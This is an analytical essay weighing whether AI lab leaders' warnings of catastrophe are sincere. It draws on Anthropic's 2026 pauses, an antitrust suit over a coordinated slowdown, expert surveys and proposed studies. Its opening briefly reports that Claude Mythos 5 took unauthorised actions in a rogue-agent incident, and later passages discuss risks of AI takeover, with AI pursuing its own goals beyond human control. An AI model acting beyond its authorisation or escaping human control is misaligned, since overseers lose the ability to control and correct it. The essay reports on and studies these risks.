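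In early September 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause followed two incidents, and that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of them. A company that feared only lawsuits and bad publicity would also have wanted to stop and investigate.

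That explanation fits less well with the delay Amodei announced on 30 November, because he said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of teaching it from data, by at least six weeks so that it could improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that this is a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving AI's capabilities to safety work. This may be the greater sacrifice, since it takes skilled people away from the race.

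The AI Futures Project thinks the delay will do little to hold back dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the group's median estimate of the slowdown as only two to three days, though its forecasters suspect this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay. The cost to Anthropic could be much larger than this small benefit to the world suggests, since customers may go elsewhere if a model is six weeks late.

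Lifland has more praise for another of Amodei's measures, waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve the next. The group predicts that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, the full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, to $98.85. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) values the company at $1.5 trillion at its initial price of $83 a share, so the rise was worth roughly $130 billion. Other news may have contributed, and Amodei could not have counted on the rise. But if he expected investors to welcome restraint, he would have expected the delay to cost much less.

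In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, and dropped its promises to pause regardless of what rivals did. A commenter on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a piece of fiction on LessWrong, quotes a weaker requirement that remains, to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This requirement lapses once Anthropic no longer has a lead over its rivals.

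A frightened founder might well prefer the new rule, because a careful lab that pauses after its rivals have caught up loses influence without stopping them. But a founder who cared only about profit might prefer it too, since it never requires Anthropic to fall behind. A promise to pause is easy to make while models are weak. Anthropic dropped its promise when its models were becoming powerful enough for a pause to be expensive, and in the same year that it sold shares to the public. This is probably the best single piece of evidence against its leaders' sincerity, though leaders who had sincerely concluded that pausing alone was useless would do the same.

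### Slowing down together

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to progress more slowly than competition required, which would give subscribers less for their money.

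The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Whether a company slows alone or by agreement also matters for judging its sincerity. A company that slows alone may lose customers to its rivals. If they all slow together, none loses customers by slowing, and each can spend less on the race. Companies that feared a catastrophe but didn't trust one another would want such an agreement, but so would unafraid companies that wanted to spend less without losing customers.

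The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement asking governments to support a worldwide slowdown of automated AI development. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Signing required little of them, because they were asking others to act and their own companies could continue their work in the meantime.

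The lawsuit makes it more expensive to act on such statements. Amodei had anticipated this and asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety discussions. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. If the founders keep coordinating despite the risk of damages, that will be better evidence of their sincerity than agreeing with Amodei on social media. If they stop, they can blame the law, whether or not they ever meant to slow down.

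President Trump, who has called attempts to limit AI part of a conspiracy, asked why industry leaders would call for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His question poses a problem for the explanation that the warnings are hype, but the leaders might expect the rules to be much milder than he does, or to hurt their rivals more than themselves.

Companies have also cited safety as a reason both for and against going public. According to Huxiu, OpenAI announced that it would not go public in 2026, and Altman said that doing so would be unwise while work on safety and alignment was unfinished. But some people close to the matter argued that concern about safety strengthened the case for Anthropic's share sale, since a public company faces stricter disclosure rules and more outside scrutiny. OpenAI also had to repair its reputation after a hacking scandal, and Anthropic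 needed money. Since a company can cite safety for either decision, neither is good evidence that it is afraid.

### The charge that believers would stop

The Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Amodei signed. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center published a statement against his company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week.

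The signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement include Soares, who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' main complaints: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages while warning everyone else about it, has weakened its own safety policy, and has lobbied to weaken safety bills.

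Some of the signatories think Anthropic believes these warnings, although the strongest charge against the founders is that anyone who believed them would stop. Two months before signing, Marcus wrote that the belief seemed real. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, spoke of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which accuses the company of persuading itself more than of lying.

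Amodei answers that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. His answer rests on the founders' argument that a lab that stopped alone would be replaced by a less careful one.

Lifland, who is as worried as anyone at Anthropic, disagrees. He and his colleagues would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then proceed as slowly as they could without losing. But their plan depends mainly on governments, so it is a weaker argument for one company to stop alone.

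Anthropic could also stay slightly behind its rivals, as a frightened company might, and still study powerful models, recruit safety researchers and publish what it learned. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. Mowshowitz (2026) uses this concession against him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei says that the leader has more influence. He may be right, but he also has a financial reason to believe it, because his company is worth more if it leads.

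Suppose an observer starts out 50% confident that a founder fears catastrophe, and that 70% of founders who fear it would carry on, for reasons like Amodei's, as would 95% of those who don't. Learning that the founder had carried on should then lower the observer's confidence to about 42%. The drop is fairly small because, under the common-cause explanation, frightened people also have a reason to build. The people still running labs are also a selected group, since frightened people who could not accept that reason have left or never started.

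### When restraint pays

Some acts that seem to go against a company's interests may be intended to benefit it later. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see Anthropic's conditional proposal for a pause as part of a long effort to position the company, along with its defence work, cybersecurity and lobbying.

A person who believes in AGI's power has an unusually strong reason to make such investments. Suppose that delaying a model costs a company $5 billion, but the resulting reputation for caution raises its chance of dominating the AGI market by a tenth of a percentage point. The delay makes financial sense to a founder who expects that market position to be worth $10 trillion, because the average gain is $10 billion, but not to one who expects it to be worth $1 trillion, because the average gain is then only $1 billion.

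Neither of these founders is afraid. The delay distinguishes between them because they disagree about how valuable AGI will be. In Spence's example, education identified the productive workers because it was harder for the others to get. But if restraint requires little sacrifice from anyone who believes in AGI's power, it can't identify which of them are frightened. An observer who sees a lab give up revenue may correctly conclude that its founder believes in AGI's power and then wrongly conclude that the founder fears it.

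Belief that AGI is near makes a company's restraint even harder to interpret. Someone who expects AGI within two years may care little about this year's sales and a great deal about whether governments will trust the company when it arrives. The restraint that critics call a pose and admirers call a sacrifice could therefore be a calculated attempt to earn that trust.

Restraint of this kind benefits the company only if it keeps competing to build AGI and investors, officials or recruits notice the restraint. An act is therefore better evidence of fear if the person gives up their own share in AGI's success, or if they did not expect those groups to hear about it.

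### Which acts reveal the most

The table ranks the acts by how well they distinguish a person who fears catastrophe from one who merely believes in AGI's power.

| Rank | Act | Who bore the cost | Why an unafraid person might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kokotajlo refuses to promise silence | Kokotajlo, who risked most of his family's wealth | Anger at OpenAI's leaders |
| 2 | Amodei's team holds up Microsoft's investment | OpenAI | More power for the team |
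| 3 | Coxon resigns with a warning | Coxon | Fame, or a career in campaigning |
| 4 | Anthropic delays its next model without an incident | Anthropic's shareholders | A better reputation with investors and officials |
| 5 | Anthropic holds back the first Claude | Anthropic's shareholders | The company was not ready to sell it |
| 6 | Anthropic gives up the Pentagon contract | Anthropic's shareholders | Objections to surveillance and autonomous weapons |
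| 7 | Labs pay for safety research | Their shareholders | Better products and easier recruitment |
| 8 | Founders pledge to give away their wealth | The founders and their heirs | Generosity |
| 9 | Founders call for a joint slowdown | Nobody, unless the lawsuit succeeds | Less competition |

Kokotajlo ranks first because he risked his own money and gave up his place in the race to build AGI. The Microsoft episode might rank first if a document from the time confirmed it, because Amodei's team had no public audience to impress. Coxon's act resembles Kokotajlo's, but Coxon had a much larger audience and less time to earn shares.

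The November delay ranks above the first Claude because Anthropic's leaders knew by then how much a leading model was worth. It would rank higher if the company had also stopped its other research, or if its shares had fallen. The charitable pledges may involve more money than everything else in the table, but a philanthropist who didn't fear AI would make them just as readily.

Employees carried out two of the top three acts in the table, and Amodei was also an employee when his team held up Microsoft's money. These acts are good evidence that some people inside the labs have feared AGI, and the Microsoft episode suggests that Amodei feared it before he had a company. They are much weaker evidence about what Altman, Musk or Hassabis believes now. None of the acts in the table required a founder to give up the chance to build AGI. Keeping the promise in OpenAI's Charter to step aside for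 a safer project would have required that.

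## Do people who expect powerful AI but own no part of it give the same warnings?

If founders warn of catastrophe because they believe in AGI's power, people who share that belief but have no stake in an AI company should warn about as often. These people, and people whose stake has changed, are a more useful comparison than technology executives who have a stake but have stated no fear, because the executives' firms differ from AI labs in many other ways.

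### Convinced people without shares

Yudkowsky and Soares believe in AGI's power as firmly as any founder, have never run an AI company, and warn more strongly than the founders do. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies mentions others with no corporate incentive, including Lina Khan. In 2023, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, Khan said she had to stay an optimist, then put the chance that AI will kill everyone at "Maybe, like, 15 percent", which is within Amodei's range of 10 to 25%. Altman, a founder, said less about extinction when he addressed Congress that year. The supplement notes that he listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and jobs but left out the threat to humanity's existence that he had described in 2015.

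Yudkowsky and Soares have other interests, since their institute depends on donations and their reputations depend on people taking the danger seriously. But they want the labs to stop, so they can't be warning in order to help the labs succeed. Someone who thinks all these warnings are self-serving needs one motive for the founders and a different one for their fiercest opponents, whereas the belief that AGI will be powerful could explain why both groups give warnings.

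Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is a useful case because he gave up a job at Google. In March 2023, while still employed there, he told CBS that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. He resigned that spring, saying he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without considering how this affected Google. He has kept warning since. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that we do not know how to keep it under control (Shivaune Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

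Hinton kept warning about AI after he left Google, which is evidence against the idea that he was doing it for Google's benefit. His explanation for leaving suggests that the job had kept him from speaking freely. He said in 2023 that he no longer believed AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. His fear therefore grew as he came to think AGI was near, as we would expect if belief in AGI's power causes the fear. But he changed his mind only shortly before resigning, so his case doesn't show how he would have talked about the danger if he had stayed at Google for years after becoming afraid.

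Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, also became much more alarmed after ChatGPT appeared. He doesn't run a company racing to build AGI, but he now leads a non-profit that is trying to design safer AI and needs donors who think the problem is serious. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) cites Hinton and Bengio as believing that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, and LeCun as believing the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero.

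When Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement in 2023, LeCun was the only one of the three working for a large AI company, and he was the least afraid. The hype explanation would predict the opposite. But LeCun also doubts that today's language models will lead to AGI, so the disagreement can't show whether his employer or his beliefs about AI set him apart from the other two.

### Paul Christiano's changing stake

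Paul Christiano has gained and given up a stake more than once. He led alignment work at OpenAI and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback there, a way of training AI on people's judgements of its answers. He had moved to the non-profit Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him about how AI could threaten humanity's existence. He later ran the US government's AI Safety Institute. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI.

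The foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Christiano owns none of that, but his seat on the board gives him position and influence, which are also a stake.

In 2023, when Christiano had no position at an AI company, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no time limit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he gave the danger as his reason for accepting the seat. He estimated a 4% risk of humanity losing control of AI within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He hoped to help reduce it from OpenAI's safety committee. His fear seems to have led him to take the stake, whereas the hype explanation requires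 the stake to come first.

Two months later he sounded more alarmed. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of his first lecture in Toronto, where he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be as powerless to stop them as one person against the US military. In *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), he called the previous three to six months "extremely alarming". He then told Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk of a takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

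His estimate for the coming year had risen from 4% to around 10% in under ten weeks. New evidence could explain the rise. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Some of the rise may also be noise, since he warned in 2023 that his estimate of a bad outcome might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, without any new evidence.

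It is harder to see how OpenAI would benefit from what he said. He told Patel that labs should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. Constantin reports that he expected that protection to take at least months. A pause would help OpenAI's competitors unless they paused too. He also said that he was speaking as a private citizen and that few people shared his view.

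In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, Wilkins (2026) finds the warning hard to reconcile with Christiano's seat on the board and asks why anyone who believed it wouldn't be "ripping the wires out of the walls". This objection is weaker against Christiano than against a founder, since he joined an existing company to oversee safety. But if OpenAI rejects his advice and he stays on the board, his presence may reassure the public without making anyone safer.

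Individual cases like these can refute sweeping claims. Hinton and Yudkowsky show that people can fear AI without profiting from it, and Christiano shows that someone can hold a position at a lab and still argue against its commercial interests. But the cases can't show how common such people are, because reporters choose people with something striking to say. If 200 researchers left AI companies and ten of them were frightened, newspapers would probably interview those ten. Readers might then conclude that most people who leave AI companies are afraid, although 95% were not.

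When a person's stake in AI changes, other things tend to change too. A researcher who joins a board sees confidential information, meets different people and receives more invitations to speak. Any of these could change what the researcher says about AI even if the stake had no effect.

### What researchers say in surveys

Surveys include people who never make the news. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded. She is not neutral. She wrote on worldspiritsockpuppet that she started the group because AI risk seemed plausibly the most important thing to work on. But she publishes the wording of her questions and has examined at length whether worried people are more likely to respond.

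For a 2016 survey, her team invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The team asked respondents to suppose that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% between five possible long-run outcomes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) records medians of 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for an extremely bad one.

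*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey from autumn 2023, with 2,778 participants. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was still 5%. The researchers also asked directly, in three versions of a question, about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The medians were 5%, 5% and 10%, and the averages ranged from 14% to 19%. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of participants gave at least 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range.

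A founder who gives extinction a 10% chance is more worried than the typical AI researcher, but many researchers are just as worried. This is fairly strong evidence that such estimates are not a sales technique, because most of these researchers would gain nothing personally from frightening the public. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers in industry and in academia both gave medians of at least 5%.

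The surveys do not control for belief in AGI's power, however. In 2023 the participants' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, much later than most lab founders expect. A typical participant therefore differs from a founder in belief as well as in ownership.

One result counts against a simple version of the common-cause explanation. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, that forecast moved from 2060 to 2047. If expecting AGI sooner makes people more afraid, the researchers' fear should have grown, but the median chance they gave of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%, and the average chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. Respondents were told to assume, when answering the question about outcomes, that the machines would eventually exist, so perhaps the date didn't affect their answers. The shift may also be too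 small to frighten anyone, since both dates are decades away.

Field looked more directly at which beliefs go together. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives average ratings for five of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
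|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that, in a group made up mostly of academics, people who thought AGI was too distant to worry about also tended to be less concerned about catastrophe. The common-cause explanation depends on this link between belief and fear.

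The industry group was the most inclined to call the risks overstated, whereas it should have been the most worried if people who make a living from AI exaggerated its dangers. But the group's averages are consistent with only about 14 people, and the safety researchers' averages with about seven. The difference of 0.30 between industry and academia on that statement is smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.35, so it could easily be chance. "Industry" also covers any engineer who works with AI, and few of them would own shares in a lab trying to build AGI.

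Field also found that experts' views of AI tend to form two clusters. Some expect it to be a controllable tool, and others an agent that will develop drives of its own. Those who saw it as a tool wanted AGI sooner. Someone who sees AGI as a tool could therefore expect it to be very powerful and want to build it without being afraid. Belief in AGI's power seems to lead to fear mainly in those who also doubt that people can control it.

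Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, are much less worried about AI than AI specialists are. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Neither group needed a stake in an AI lab to reach its estimate. The superforecasters may be better at judging probabilities, or the specialists may know more about AI. The specialists may also have entered the field because they already thought AI would be important.

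### How experts select themselves

People who think AI will never amount to much are likely to study something else, so Grace's survey of AI experts wouldn't include them. The survey can show what AI researchers believe, but not whether they came to believe it by working on AI. Selection can also work in the opposite direction, since people who think AI is too dangerous to build may leave the field. Selection is even stronger in public debate, because few people write essays about a danger they consider minor.

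A survey at Harvard shows how large such effects might be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of Grace's extinction question to people who had come to hear about the risk. Before the event, their average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in 2023. The Harvard survey added a phrase to the question and took place more than two years later, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

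Grace tried to avoid attracting only worried people. Her invitations described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and she offered $50 to anyone who took part. Even so, only 15% of the people she contacted took part, so the 5% median is less certain than its stability makes it look. About 58% of participants gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If 48% of the people who didn't answer would have done the same, the share among everyone she invited would be just under half, and the median would fall below 5%.

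AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that the survey mainly attracted worried researchers. Only about 10% of participants said they were particularly interested in the social impact of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought about it little or not at all gave the same 5% median for extinction or disempowerment, and they are unlikely to have joined to raise the alarm. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Women were less likely to take part and gave less extreme predictions in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to answer, and they were more worried than average.

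Some sceptics deliberately decline to take part in the surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he had read the questions and declined because many were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. In 2024 Grace's team asked people who had declined for their reasons. Only 12 replied, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

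A larger problem may be that people's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI fell nearly a millionfold after they were shown the odds of other unlikely events and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that this applies to its participants, since those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. Even so, comparing groups who answered the same question seems safer than treating the 5% figure as a measurement.

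### Three studies that could separate the explanations

None of these surveys compares lab founders or employees with people who hold the same beliefs but have no stake. Researchers could make that comparison in at least three ways.

**An anonymous survey of lab staff.** Employees may not trust a promise of anonymity from a researcher their employer has allowed to survey them. Randomised response protects them even if the researcher keeps every answer. Each employee secretly tosses a coin, then answers "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose the question is whether AI has at least a 10% chance of killing everyone, and 700 of 1,000 employees say yes. About 500 of them said yes because their coin landed heads, so the other 200 came from the 500 or so who answered truthfully. The researcher can conclude that about 40% of the staff believe the chance is that high, give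 or take six percentage points, without knowing which ones.

The researcher should also ask a second random group of employees the same question directly and under their own names. If staff exaggerate their fear for the company's benefit, fewer will express it when the coin protects them. If more express it, staff have been playing the danger down, as Coxon said of Anthropic's executives. A breakdown by rank would also test Marks's remark that senior staff are more concerned.

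A panel could follow people as their stakes in AI change, recording their estimates before and after they join a lab, leave one or sell their shares. The Forecasting Research Institute already has something similar, though for a different purpose. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes repeated surveys of the same experts, who completed three rounds between June and November 2025 and typically spent 44 minutes on each.

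People often change jobs because their opinions have changed, as Hinton and Christiano did, so the best events to study are those whose dates employees don't choose. For example, after a company goes public, its staff usually have to wait several months to sell their shares, and the wait often ends for many of them on the same day. The panel would also need outsiders who are equally convinced that AI will be powerful, to account for news that affects everyone. If employees' average estimate of the risk rose from 12% to 20% while the outsiders' rose from 10% to 17%, only one percentage point of the employees' rise would need an explanation specific to them.

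Such a panel should ask people for their own probabilities in plain terms. *Introducing LEAP* recounts that the Forecasting Research Institute had to reword one of its results after readers complained. Experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would later choose "rapid" to describe AI progress by 2030, but the figure looked like the experts' own probability of rapid progress.

Each founder presumably invited people who believed in AGI's power but declined to help found a lab. Researchers could match founders with these people using forecasts that both made before the decision, and then compare their later warnings. The forecasts should cover when AGI will arrive and what it will be able to do. Matching people on how afraid they were would remove some of the difference the researchers want to measure.

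The explanations predict different results.

| Study | The power belief causes the warnings | The warnings are strategic | Founders and staff persuade themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Staff are about as afraid with the coin as without it, and about as afraid as equally convinced outsiders | Fewer staff express fear when the coin protects them | The coin makes little difference, but long-serving staff differ from outsiders who started with the same beliefs |
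| Panel | Fear comes before the new stake and changes little afterwards | Public warnings change soon after the stake does, while private estimates stay the same | Private estimates drift over months or years in a job and change back slowly afterwards |
| Founders and decliners | Both groups warn about equally often, though founders trust their own lab more | Founders warn more often when it benefits their company | The groups are alike at first and grow apart as founders keep making their case |

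The anonymous survey would not detect employees who are sincerely afraid but mention their fear only when it helps the company, because they would give the same answer with or without the coin. The panel could detect them if it collected people's public statements alongside their private estimates.

The comparison of founders would suffer most from small numbers. Suppose researchers found 20 founders and 20 people who had declined, and that each person in both groups had a 60% chance of warning of catastrophe. Chance alone would often produce a gap of 15 percentage points, and only a gap of about 30 points would be convincing. A study of that size could easily miss a modest financial motive to warn. There are far more employees, so the first two studies could detect much smaller effects, but they would show how a stake affects staff, who have less to gain than founders and less control over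 what the company says.
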